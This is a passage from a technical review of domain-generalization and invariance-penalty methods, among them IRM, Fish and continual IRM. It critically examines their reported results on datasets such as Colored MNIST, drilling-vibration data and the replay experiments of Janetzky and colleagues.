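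Even the 4.3 points are hard to explain from the published formula, because the mask depends on the scale of the gradients. If the gradient of one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has a total length of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00024. Its variance between fields is so small that the mask equals 1 to seven decimal places and has almost no effect. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the gradients, so either they were unusually large or the code does something the formula leaves out.

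The test is also closer to the training data than it sounds. It withholds ARB's law and biology problems from training, but the four fields already include law and medicine. Such scores are also sensitive to overlap. In a separate check that allowed versions of the same problem to appear in both the training and test data, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2 per cent, slightly above GPT-4.5's 88.7.

Every reasoning problem appears in all four fields, so the field doesn't help predict the answer, and a model can ignore it without losing accuracy. In Fomin's malicious prompt data, by contrast, you can often tell a prompt's label from the collection it came from. Developers who can write the same example for several domains can remove this link between domain and label, but those who inherit their data usually can't.

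### Oil wells in new fields

In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted the severity of stick-slip, a damaging vibration in which a drill bit repeatedly jams and then spins free. Sensors at the bit are expensive, so the model has to infer the severity from a minute of surface measurements. Each well is a domain. The model was trained on six wells and tested on three from two other fields.

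Yahia and colleagues compared IRM and an adversarial model similar to DANN against an ordinary recurrent network. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true severity curves, adjusted for differences in timing and averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Test well | Baseline | Adversarial | IRM | Baseline after fine-tuning on the test well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
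| 2 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Both methods reduce the error at every well, by about 11 per cent on average for the adversarial model and 8 per cent for IRM. Yahia and colleagues give more importance to severe vibration, which their approach detected 60 per cent of the time and the baseline detected 20 per cent of the time. The baseline classified most severe cases one level too low, so this difference depends partly on where the boundary between the classes lies.

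The three models differ in architecture as well as objective. The adversarial model and IRM pass their features through several more layers before the prediction, while the baseline has a single output unit after its features. Yahia and colleagues also chose the network's depth and regularisation strength based on the adversarial model's performance on validation wells. They don't report results for the larger network with ordinary training and its own search for settings, which would show how much of the gain comes from invariance. They also don't report the spread over the five runs.

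None of these methods can correct some errors in long horizontal sections, where friction can absorb the vibration before it reaches the surface and leave no trace of it in the surface readings. A little labelled data from the new well helped more reliably. Fine-tuning the baseline on the first 10 per cent of each test well brought its error below that of both invariance models at wells 1 and 2, and level with IRM at well 3. However, this is adaptation to the new well, and it requires a sensor at the bit for the first part of the drilling.

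## First experiments with domains arriving one at a time

A developer who must delete hospital A's images before training on hospital B's has images from only one domain at a time. The penalty works by comparing domains, so it cannot then distinguish a shortcut that works at B from a real sign of disease. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) measured the effect on coloured digits, training IRMv1 on a single domain in which colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 images, the network scored 13.5 per cent on a test domain where the link between colour and label was reversed. With 50,000 images, it scored 9.7 per cent. More data made the result worse because it only taught the network more precisely how well colour predicts the label in the training domain.

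Alesiani and colleagues wanted a method for hospitals that contribute data in turn to a shared model, which is then used at a further hospital. Storing examples from earlier hospitals could allow comparison with later ones, and Janetzky and colleagues later combined this kind of replay with invariance penalties. Alesiani and colleagues looked for an alternative to replay because it is often hard to know in advance how much a model needs. Their method passes on a probability distribution over the model's weights.

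### From one domain's distribution to the next

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. Here each weight has a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. Bayes' rule gives the distribution after $t$ domains in terms of the one before:

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_t)\ \propto\ p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1})\;p(D_t\mid\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $D_t$ for the data of domain $t$. The distribution after hospital A thus becomes the prior, or starting point, for hospital B. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network, so the method looks for an approximation $q_t$:

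$$q_t=\arg\min_q\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[R^t(\theta)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term is the loss in the current domain. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution departs from the old one. For a single weight whose standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, it equals the squared change in the mean divided by $2\sigma^2$. If training on A's images gave a weight a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the mean to 1.2 gives a divergence of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, the same move gives only 0.02. An earlier method, variational continual learning (VCL), uses only these two terms.

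Alesiani and colleagues add IRM's condition. They replace "the same classifier is best in every domain" with the requirement that the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to the classifier be zero. This checks every weight of the classifier, whereas IRMv1 checks only the overall scale of its output. To enforce the requirement they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique that solves a constrained problem by repeating simple steps. In the sequential version, each round goes as follows:

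1. Fit a copy of the classifier to the current domain, with a charge for differing from the shared classifier and another for a gradient that is not zero.
2. Set the shared classifier to the average of this copy, adjusted by a correction from step 3, and the classifier carried over from the previous domain.
3. Add the remaining disagreement and the remaining gradient to two running totals, which makes a persistent violation more expensive in the next round.

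The solver works when all the domains are available at once. In a linear simulation, its squared error on the causal weights was 0.183, compared with 0.280 for IRM and 0.827 for ERM.

The argument for using it in sequence is that the divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to weights that the old one ruled out, so after several domains only weights that all of them allow can remain. This hardly applies to the networks in the experiments, because a normal distribution never rules anything out. A model that every domain allows also need not be invariant. A model that uses colour fits both training domains well, so it would remain too. With exact Bayesian updates, the order of the domains would not matter, and the result would be the same as for the pooled data, where colour is the better predictor.

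A conflict between the gradient condition and the divergence term could still reveal that colour is unreliable. After the first domain, a colour model has a confidence of 90 per cent, but the second domain requires 80. Keeping the old confidence violates the gradient condition, and changing it increases the divergence. A shape model would need 75 per cent in both domains and so would avoid both problems. However, the distribution after the first domain already centres on a colour model, and rebuilding the features around shape would probably increase the divergence far more than a small change in confidence would.

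### Coloured digits in sequence

In the sequential experiments, the networks classified digits as even or odd. The share of wrong labels and the range of agreement between colour and label were the same as in the original Colored MNIST. The networks trained on 1,000 images from each domain, one domain after another.

The next table lists accuracies from *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, averaged over five runs. GEM (gradient episodic memory) and MER (meta-experience replay) both store 100 old examples. The last three rows are the paper's proposed methods. C-BVIRM uses the solver described above. C-VIRMv1 combines the carried-over distribution with the IRMv1 penalty, and C-VIRMG combines that distribution with a variant of IRM in which each domain trains one member of a group of classifiers.

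| Method | Training, 2 domains | Reversed test, 2 domains | Reversed test, 6 domains | Reversed test, 10 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (sequential fine-tuning) | 86.4% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| IRMv1 | 85.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| EWC | 87.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
| GEM | 87.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
| MER | 87.3% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| VCL | 89.3% | 24.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
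| C-BVIRM | 71.3% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| C-VIRMG | 69.1% | 27.9% | 27.5% | 25.2% |
| C-VIRMv1 | 51.4% | 46.0% | 47.1% | 31.0% |

All three proposed methods beat the others on the reversed test, C-VIRMv1 by a wide margin. But all the methods score below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and a model that read shape perfectly would score 75 per cent. The best method still relies partly on colour, though much less than ERM does.

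The training column suggests what took colour's place. Suppose a model follows colour on a share $s$ of the images, follows shape on a share $r$ and guesses on the rest. Its accuracies are then

$$A_{\text{train}}=0.5+0.35\,s+0.25\,r,\qquad A_{\text{reversed}}=0.5-0.40\,s+0.25\,r.$$

For C-BVIRM, the two scores give $s\approx0.56$ and $r\approx0.07$. For C-VIRMv1, they give $s\approx0.07$ and no use of shape. These estimates are rough because a network can also memorise some of its 1,000 images per domain. Still, C-VIRMv1 is mostly guessing, since it scores 51.4 per cent in training and 46.0 per cent in the test. It scores between 45.9 and 48.2 per cent on three other image collections, one of clothes and two of letters and characters, which is also consistent with guessing.

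Adding domains did not help either. The later ones contained the same shortcut at about the same strength. C-VIRMv1 fell to 31.0 per cent after ten domains, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

Alesiani and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy in the test domain, so even 46 per cent is probably too high. Some of the baseline figures also look odd. EWC and GEM work quite differently but have identical entries in the table, and VCL scores exactly 24.9 per cent on all four image collections.

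With both domains available at once, IRMv1 reached 67.5 per cent in the same paper, close to what Arjovsky and colleagues had found. C-VIRMv1 reached 66.6 per cent, so keeping a distribution over the weights does little harm in itself. For the joint IRMv1 scores, the formulas above give $s\approx0.04$ and $r\approx0.77$, so this network did learn shape. The fall from 67 per cent to 46 or less under sequential training may be partly due to having less data, because the joint experiment used 50,000 images and the sequential ones only 1,000 per domain. A joint run on 1,000 images per domain, or a sequential run on the full data, would have separated the two effects.

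### Making two domains out of one

The same paper addresses the missing comparison more successfully with environment inference, a technique from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel. The technique starts with an ordinary model and searches for the division of the data on which that model most violates IRM's condition. On coloured digits, the ordinary model relies on colour, so the search tends to separate images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. Colour then predicts the label in opposite ways in the two parts, which IRM can detect easily.

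Using only the 90 per cent domain, IRMv1 with inferred domains scored as follows on the reversed test.

| Images | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with inferred domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 42.9% |
| 50,000 | 9.7% | 67.2% |

With 50,000 images, one domain worked as well as two, but the technique did not improve IRMv1 with 1,000 images, as in the sequential experiments. The amount of data can therefore matter a lot in this task.

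This success depends on the ordinary model learning the shortcut first. If shape matched the label 90 per cent of the time and colour 80 per cent, an ordinary model would rely mainly on shape. The search would then divide the images by whether shape matches the label, and IRM would learn to rely less on shape. A developer with data from only one hospital cannot tell which case applies without knowing which feature is the shortcut.

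### Why alternating between domains favours agreement

Other researchers treat a sequence of domains as a training technique. A few lines of algebra explain the idea. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses at hospitals A and B for the current weights $\theta$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices of second derivatives. Take a small step of size $\alpha$ on A and then one on B. The first step changes the gradient that the second step uses, from $g_B$ to about $g_B-\alpha H_B g_A$. The total movement is

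$$\text{A then B:}\quad -\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\alpha^2H_Bg_A,\qquad \text{B then A:}\quad -\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\alpha^2H_Ag_B,$$

apart from terms of order $\alpha^3$. The average of the two orders is

$$-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\big(H_Bg_A+H_Ag_B\big)=-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B).$$

The first part is an ordinary step on the pooled data. The second moves the weights to increase $g_A\cdot g_B$, the inner product of the two gradients. This product is positive when a step that improves the model on one hospital's data also improves it on the other's.

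A model with a single weight shows the size of the effect. Let the losses be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ at hospital A and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$ at hospital B, and start at $\theta=0.5$ with $\alpha=0.1$. A pooled step leads to 0.4. Training on A and then B leads to 0.395, and the reverse order leads to 0.415. Each order ends closer than the pooled step to the best value for the hospital that came last, which is a very small instance of forgetting. Only the average of the two orders, 0.405, isolates the agreement term, which adds 0.005 to the pooled result.

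The term is related to IRM. The two gradients cancel where the pooled loss is lowest, so $g_B=-g_A$ and the inner product is $-\|g_A\|^2$. This is zero only if both gradients are zero, which means the same weights are best at both hospitals. For the colour model described earlier, the gradients with respect to the output scale are −0.087 and +0.087. Their product is about −0.0075, which has the same magnitude as the IRMv1 penalty in each domain.

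The derivation also shows why a single pass through the hospitals does not produce this effect. The effect requires both orders, A before B and B before A, so training must return to A after B many times. A single pass through four hospitals provides only one of 24 possible orders. The effect also requires steps small enough to keep the weights near their starting point. In a single pass, thousands of updates at A bring $g_A$ close to zero before the first image from B arrives, so $H_Bg_A$ is also close to zero and the agreement term disappears.

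### Experiments with alternating updates

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, took the idea from lifelong learning but applied it to a fixed set of training domains. They extend a meta-learning method, which practises for the final test by taking a step on some domains and judging the result on another. For hospitals A, B and C in that order, their loss is

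$$L_A(\theta)+\beta L_B\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_A\big)+\beta L_C\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla(L_A+L_B)\big).$$

So the model has to do well on B after a step on A, and on C after a step on each of A and B. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the later hospitals count. The method shuffles the order of the domains in every iteration. A faster version takes one step on each domain in turn, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. On PACS, it trains in 11.04 minutes, almost as fast as pooled ERM at 10.98, while the full method takes 72.64.

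The full method beat pooled ERM on all three datasets, scoring 81.5 per cent against 79.1 on PACS, 73.5 against 71.2 on VLCS, and 92.8 against 92.2 on human actions filmed from five camera angles. On VLCS, a separate classifier was also less accurate at identifying the domain from the method's features. The gains may not all come from gradient agreement, because the derivation assumes a small step and the fast version used a step size of 1.0 on the action videos.

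Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, developed nearly the same fast algorithm and called it Fish. They proved that, for small steps, its average update consists of the pooled gradient and a term that increases the inner products between the domains' gradients. They tested it on pictures of squares and ovals. Each training domain had its own two colours, one for each shape, and the test assigned the colours at random. With ten domains, Fish scored 100 per cent and ERM scored 50. ERM reached 95 per cent only with 40 or more domains.

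Two controls suggest that the alternation between domains produced this result. When Shi and colleagues filled the batches at random regardless of domain, accuracy fell back to 50 per cent. Accuracy was also 50 per cent, for any number of domains, when they used Reptile, a similar algorithm that takes its consecutive steps within one domain. The Reptile control is closer to the case where hospitals arrive one at a time.

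Fish's advantage over ERM is smaller on less artificial data. Across the seven DomainBed datasets, Fish averages 67.1 per cent accuracy and ERM 67.0. On Colored MNIST, Fish scores 51.6 per cent and ERM 52.0, averaged over the three hidden domains. Fish does well on the squares and ovals because each colour helps predict the label in only one domain. In Colored MNIST, colour helps predict the label in both of the usual training domains, which limits Fish as it limits ANDMask.

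Fish did better on Camelyon17, the hospital data. Shi and colleagues report two sets of results, with Fish ahead of ERM by 74.7 to 70.3 per cent in one and 79.5 to 73.3 in the other. The lead is encouraging but uncertain even with ten runs, because ERM's scores varied between runs by 6.4 and 9.9 points. The Fish models also started from a partly trained ERM model. On wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, Fish scored 22.0 on a measure that weights all species equally, well below the published 31.0 for ERM. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly when there are many domains.

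Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, trace a weakness of Fish to its alternation between domains. On Colored MNIST and PACS, the angle between Fish's updates and the individual domains' gradients fluctuated considerably, and they saw no significant improvement over ERM. Their alternative trains a separate copy of the model on each domain, starting from the same weights, then combines the copies' weight changes while keeping the result close to their average. This removes the effect of order, but every round needs data from all the domains.

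### Practising on altered images

One meta-learning method does work with a single domain at a time. Volpi, Larlus and Rogez (2020), in *Continual Adaptation of Visual Representations via Domain Randomization and Meta-learning*, create artificial domains by altering the current images, for instance their brightness or contrast. Let $L$ be the loss on the original images and $L_T$ the loss on the altered ones. Before each real update, the method takes a trial step on the altered images, $\hat\theta=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_T(\theta)$, and then minimises

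$$L(\theta)+\beta L(\hat\theta)+\gamma L_T(\hat\theta).$$

The second term asks the model to remain accurate on the original images after training on something different, which is a rehearsal for forgetting. The third asks it to adapt quickly. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set their importance. For a small trial step,

$$L(\hat\theta)\approx L(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_T(\theta),$$

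so the second term also rewards agreement between gradients, this time between the original images and their altered copies. The method can take as many trial steps as it needs while the current hospital's data is available, and it never has to return to an earlier hospital.

Volpi and colleagues found that models trained this way forget less when they learn successive domains of digits, picture styles or simulated streets in different weather. Altering the images without the trial steps already reduced forgetting, and a small store of old examples improved the results further. They measured accuracy on the domains the model had trained on, not on unseen ones. Any benefit at a new hospital would also depend on whether the alterations resemble the differences between hospitals. Changing the brightness may imitate another scanner, but it would not make a model rely less on the shape of an artefact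 that one laboratory's freezing method leaves in tissue.

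## Invariance penalties combined with replay of old examples

The method of Volpi and colleagues never returns to an earlier hospital, so it can compare a hospital's images only with altered copies of themselves. Storing a few old images lets every update compare images from different hospitals. In 2026, Janetzky and colleagues built five methods on this idea and tested them on unseen domains, in the most direct test so far of invariance under sequential training. They chose all settings without using the unseen domain, unlike in the sequential experiments on coloured digits.

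### Six datasets with one unseen domain each

| Dataset | Task | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | Recognise a handwritten digit | Digits turned by 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees | Digits turned by 75 degrees |
| CIFAR10C | Recognise one of ten kinds of object | Clean images, then six pairs of distortions such as snow and blur | Five other distortions, such as JPEG compression |
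| TinyImageNetC | Recognise one of 200 kinds of object | Clean images, then pairs of distortions | Three other distortions |
| WM811K | Classify faults on silicon wafers | Four groups of production lots | A fifth group |
| Covertype | Predict the type of forest from map data | Three wilderness areas | A fourth area |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in lymph node tissue | Four hospitals | A fifth hospital |

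The models train on the domains one after another. On RotatedMNIST and Covertype, they are small networks with up to 1,000 stored examples. On the other datasets, they are ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, with up to 5,000 stored examples. Every method gets the same number of updates per domain, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. On Camelyon17, 1,000 updates of at most 32 patches cover at most 32,000 of the roughly 85,000 patches from an average hospital, so no model trains on all the data even once.

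The scores are accuracies in the unseen domain, except on WM811K, where they are macro F1, which gives rare faults the same weight as common ones. Each score is the mean of three runs, each with its own search over twenty random settings.

### Comparing the model with a stored summary

Janetzky and colleagues first tried a version that needs no old images, which they call naive. When training on a domain ends, the method stores a summary $\Phi$ of it, such as the average loss for V-REx or the mean and covariance of the features for CORAL. In domain $s$, the penalty is

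$$P_s=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{s'=1}^{s-1} d\big(\hat\phi_s,\Phi_{s'}\big),$$

where $\hat\phi_s$ is the same statistic on the current batch and $d$ is a distance, such as the squared difference. This would suit a hospital that may share averages but not patients' images.

The trouble is that the summary describes the model as it was at the time. The colour problem shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model trains first on the domain where colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, and follows colour. The method stores an error of 0.10. In the next domain, where colour agrees 80 per cent of the time, a colour model has an error of 0.20 and a shape model an error of 0.25. The V-REx version of the penalty is then

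$$(0.20-0.10)^2=0.01\ \text{for colour},\qquad (0.25-0.10)^2=0.0225\ \text{for shape}.$$

The penalty now favours the shortcut at any weight. A fair comparison would measure the same model's error in both domains, which would make the shape model's penalty zero.

Sequential fine-tuning averaged 50.4 over the six datasets. Four of the naive versions did slightly better, with averages from 51.3 for Fishr to 53.6 for CORAL. On Covertype, all four scored about 8 per cent, the same as fine-tuning.

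The naive version of ANDMask averaged 19.0. It scored 49.5 per cent on Camelyon17 and 0.5 per cent on TinyImageNetC, both no better than random guessing. The method's formula may explain these scores. The method stores the average gradient from each earlier domain and updates a weight only if the current gradient has the same sign as the stored ones. During training on the second domain, the stored gradient never changes, so each weight can move in only one direction. If a weight moves too far, the current gradient changes sign and the mask blocks the correction. Noise in the current gradient makes this worse, because the mask lets through only the noise that points in the allowed direction.

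### Comparing old and new images in the same update

The full methods draw a batch from the current domain and a batch from the stored examples of each earlier one. They then minimise

$$L_{\text{replay}}+\lambda P_s+\beta L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on all these batches together. $P_s$ is the invariance penalty, now calculated for the current model in every domain. For CORAL it is

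$$P_s=\frac1s\sum_{s'\le s}\Big(\big\|\hat\mu_{s'}-\bar\mu\big\|^2+\big\|\hat\Sigma_{s'}-\bar\Sigma\big\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $\hat\mu_{s'}$ and $\hat\Sigma_{s'}$ are the mean and covariance of the features in the batch from domain $s'$, and $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are their averages over the domains so far. CL-VREX uses the variance of the domain losses instead, CL-Fishr matches gradient variances in the final classifier, and CL-MMD matches kernel mean embeddings, which it approximates with 128 random features. CL-ANDMask has no separate penalty term. It weakens the update wherever the gradients of the domains disagree in sign.

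The last term is the alignment loss:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{s'<s} d\big(\hat\phi_{s'},\Phi_{s'}\big).$$

This penalty resembles the naive one, but it compares hospital A's stored images with hospital A's own summary, whereas the naive penalty compares hospital B's images with that summary. Janetzky and colleagues added it because statistics from a small store are noisy and the statistics of the replayed images drift as the model changes. CL-VREX and CL-ANDMask keep the model's outputs on each stored example close to those recorded earlier, rather than aligning a summary of the whole domain.

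The invariance penalty and the alignment loss can work against each other. Suppose a feature averaged 1 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B when the model finished training on each. During training on hospital C, the penalty is lowest when all three averages are equal, and the alignment loss is lowest when A stays at 1 and B at 2. With equal weights, and ignoring the classification loss, the averages settle at 1.2 for A, 1.8 for B and 1.5 for C. So the combined method reduces the differences between hospitals but does not remove them.

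Alignment can also preserve a shortcut. If the model relied on colour in the first domain, CL-VREX records those outputs, and any later switch to shape raises the alignment loss. Janetzky and colleagues illustrate their idea with a colour shortcut, but none of their six datasets has a deliberately added one, so their experiments do not measure how serious this problem is.

### Splitting the gain

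The five full methods averaged 64.7 (CL-CORAL), 63.4 (CL-VREX), 63.1 (CL-MMD), 60.9 (CL-ANDMask) and 60.3 (CL-Fishr). All are about ten points or more above sequential fine-tuning, but they also replay old examples, which fine-tuning does not. The best baseline with replay, ER-ACE, scored 62.8. The next table lists it between fine-tuning and the best full method. The differences are computed from the paper's scores.

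| Dataset | Fine-tuning | ER-ACE | CL-CORAL | ER-ACE minus fine-tuning | CL-CORAL minus ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 39.5 | 67.5 | 72.8 | +28.0 | +5.3 |
| CIFAR10C | 66.3 | 66.9 | 68.5 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| TinyImageNetC | 18.5 | 29.0 | 25.0 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| WM811K | 82.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 | +2.6 | −0.6 |
| Covertype | 8.1 | 37.7 | 45.2 | +29.6 | +7.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 91.7 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
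| Average | 50.4 | 62.8 | 64.7 | +12.4 | +1.9 |

Replay thus accounts for 12.4 of CL-CORAL's 14.3-point gain over fine-tuning, or about 87 per cent. The invariance terms account for at most the other 1.9 points, and CL-CORAL is the most favourable case for them. The five full methods average 62.5, just below ER-ACE, which uses replay alone.

The 1.9-point lead is also uncertain. The standard errors in the paper imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for the lead, and the difference between CL-CORAL and ER-ACE is less than twice its standard error on every dataset. These error estimates are rough because they come from three runs per method. CL-CORAL was also the best of five candidates, and picking the best tends to overstate its lead.

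The results for individual datasets are more informative than the average. On RotatedMNIST, all five full methods beat ER-ACE, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. Its domains differ in a regular way and the unseen domain continues the trend, which resembles the situation V-REx assumes. On TinyImageNetC, none of the five beats ER-ACE. CL-Fishr equals it at 29.0 per cent, and CL-ANDMask scores 11.8. On the hospital data, CL-CORAL and CL-VREX beat ER-ACE by just over one point, CL-MMD is level with it, and the other two are slightly below it.

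Most of the benefit of replay comes from two datasets, RotatedMNIST and Covertype. On Covertype, fine-tuning scores 8.1 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. Janetzky and colleagues balanced the dataset's six classes, so guessing should score about 17 per cent. When they halved the number of updates for every method and searched for new settings, fine-tuning rose to 27.9 per cent, though with a standard error of 5.8. Shorter training therefore recovered about two-thirds of replay's gain on this dataset. Replay's benefit over fine-tuning may be smaller than 12.4 points if the training length for fine-tuning is better chosen.

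### How close ER-ACE is to plain replay

Janetzky and colleagues did not separately run the clean comparison, which would be each full method with both added terms switched off. They say this would amount to fine-tuning with a replay store, and refer readers to the ER-ACE results. Those results are close to plain replay on some of these datasets but not on others.

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, designed ER-ACE for a different problem, in which new classes keep arriving. In plain replay, the first images of a new class often land close to an old class in the space of features, and the loss then pushes the old class away. ER-ACE prevents this by calculating two losses over different sets of classes:

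$$L_{\text{ce}}\big(\text{stored},\,C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{curr}}\big)+L_{\text{ce}}\big(\text{new},\,C_{\text{curr}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual log loss for classification, $C_{\text{curr}}$ contains the classes in the current batch of new data, and $C_{\text{old}}$ contains the other classes seen so far. The loss compares each new image only against the classes in its own batch, and each stored image against all classes seen so far.

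In the experiments on unseen domains, all classes are present from the start, so how much ER-ACE differs from plain replay depends on how many classes a batch contains. Camelyon17 has two equally common classes, and even a batch of eight patches contains both more than 99 per cent of the time, so ER-ACE is practically the same as plain replay. On TinyImageNetC, a batch of 32 images contains on average about 30 of the 200 classes. The loss on new images therefore leaves out about 85 per cent of the wrong classes, and ER-ACE becomes quite a different method from plain replay. TinyImageNetC is also the dataset on which ER-ACE does best against CL-CORAL.

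Nobody knows whether ER-ACE does better or worse than plain replay when only the domain changes. It helps a great deal when new classes arrive. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Caccia and colleagues raised final accuracy from 26.7 per cent with plain replay to 42.6 per cent with ER-ACE, although with data augmentation the gap shrank to 40.3 per cent for plain replay against 43.4 for ER-ACE. If ER-ACE also helps when only the domain changes, plain replay would score below 62.8 on average, and the invariance terms would account for more of the improvement. They would account for less if ignoring absent classes hurts in that setting.

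The methods may also differ in how much they replay. The full methods take a batch from every earlier domain at each update. If these batches are equally large, three-quarters of the images in each update at the fourth hospital are old. For ER-ACE, Caccia and colleagues originally paired ten new examples with ten stored ones. Janetzky and colleagues equalise the number of updates but not the number of images per update, so a full method may have trained more on old domains than ER-ACE. However, tuning probably favours ER-ACE slightly, because its twenty trials cover only the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, while CL-CORAL also has $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to tune.

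### What the penalty and the alignment loss each add

On RotatedMNIST and Covertype, Janetzky and colleagues also ran the full methods with $\beta=0$, which keeps replay and the penalty but removes the alignment loss. The table shows the average score over the two datasets.

| Method | Replay and penalty | Replay, penalty and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CL-VREX | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| CL-Fishr | 56.1 | 47.8 |
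| CL-CORAL | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| CL-MMD | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| CL-ANDMask | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| Average of the five | 52.8 | 54.8 |

ER-ACE averages 52.6 on the same two datasets, so adding an invariance penalty to replay gained 0.2 points on average, and adding alignment gained another two. For CL-CORAL, the penalty gained 0.9 points over ER-ACE, and alignment added 5.5 more. On Covertype, CL-CORAL scored 37.5 per cent without alignment, close to ER-ACE's 37.7, so its large advantage there depends entirely on alignment.

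CL-Fishr shows the opposite pattern. Without alignment it beats ER-ACE by 3.5 points, mostly because it reaches 74.7 per cent on RotatedMNIST, tied for the best result of any sequential method. With alignment it loses more than eight points. Its score on Covertype falls from 37.5 to 27.0, with a standard error of 7.7, so one or two bad runs may have caused much of the drop.

A second ablation tested whether the stored summaries must stay fixed. At the end of every domain, the researchers recalculated the summaries of all earlier domains with the current model and the stored examples. Over five datasets, excluding TinyImageNetC, this lowered the average for CL-CORAL from 72.6 to 67.5 and for CL-VREX from 70.8 to 67.7. CL-MMD and CL-Fishr also fell, and all four ended below ER-ACE, which averages 69.6 on these datasets. The losses were most consistent on the wafer data, where every method dropped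 by 7 to 14 points. The largest single loss was on CIFAR10C, where CL-Fishr fell from 64.2 to 22.9 per cent. On RotatedMNIST, CL-CORAL and CL-VREX improved by almost two points.

Janetzky and colleagues conclude that keeping the summaries fixed matters for generalisation as well as for forgetting. The result supports this but does not show whether invariance produced the gain. Keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour on old examples is an established way to reduce forgetting. For example, dark experience replay, as described by Caccia and colleagues, stores the model's outputs with each example and trains the later model to reproduce them. The alignment loss in CL-VREX and CL-ANDMask does nearly the same and involves no comparison between domains.

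One more run, using replay and alignment with $\lambda=0$, would have separated the two effects. Janetzky and colleagues argue that removing the penalty would also remove the statistics to be aligned. But a method can calculate the mean and covariance of a hospital's features, and keep them near their stored values, without comparing hospitals. If that version matched CL-CORAL, the remaining 1.9 points would come from remembering old domains better, and the penalty would have contributed little or nothing.

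### Smaller stores, shorter training and other unseen domains

The study repeats the comparison under four other conditions on three of the datasets, RotatedMNIST, CIFAR10C and Covertype, searching for settings again each time. The next table shows average scores on these three datasets for the main experiment and the four other conditions. The best replay baseline is chosen from ER-ACE and two other methods that store old examples, FDR and STAR.

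| Condition | ER-ACE | Best replay baseline | Best full method | Average of the five full methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 57.4 | 58.4 (STAR) | 62.2 (CL-CORAL) | 58.8 |
| Half the store | 52.8 | 53.8 (FDR) | 57.5 (CL-VREX) | 55.7 |
| A quarter of the store | 51.8 | 54.8 (FDR) | 58.4 (CL-VREX) | 54.5 |
| Half the updates | 55.0 | 57.2 (FDR) | 58.5 (CL-CORAL) | 55.9 |
| Other unseen domains | 58.1 | 59.3 (FDR) | 59.8 (CL-ANDMask) | 58.8 |

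With half the store, the best full method scores 57.5 and the best replay baseline scores 53.8. This lead is about twice CL-CORAL's lead in the main experiment because of the choice of datasets, not the smaller store. On these three datasets, the lead is 3.8 points with the full store and stays between 3.6 and 3.8 as the store shrinks.

CL-VREX's lead over ER-ACE grows from 2.0 points to 4.7 and then 6.6 as fewer examples are stored. Most of this growth comes from RotatedMNIST, where ER-ACE drops from 67.5 to 54.0 per cent and CL-VREX only from 70.2 to 67.1. A network can memorise a few hundred stored digits, and a penalty that compares whole domains might make this less harmful. But CL-VREX's score of 67.1 has a standard error of 8.1, and FDR scored higher with a quarter of the store than with half of it, so chance clearly affects these comparisons.

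The advantage shrinks when the unseen domain is changed to upright digits, images with altered brightness and contrast, or the Rawah wilderness area in Covertype. The best full method led by 59.8 to 59.3, and CL-CORAL, which won the main experiment, fell slightly behind ER-ACE. On Covertype, plain fine-tuning did best with 49.2 per cent. The best full method reached 42.4 and ER-ACE 40.2, so replay alone lowered the score by nine points. This would happen if the last training area resembled Rawah more than the earlier ones did, because fine-tuning adapts most closely to the last domain.

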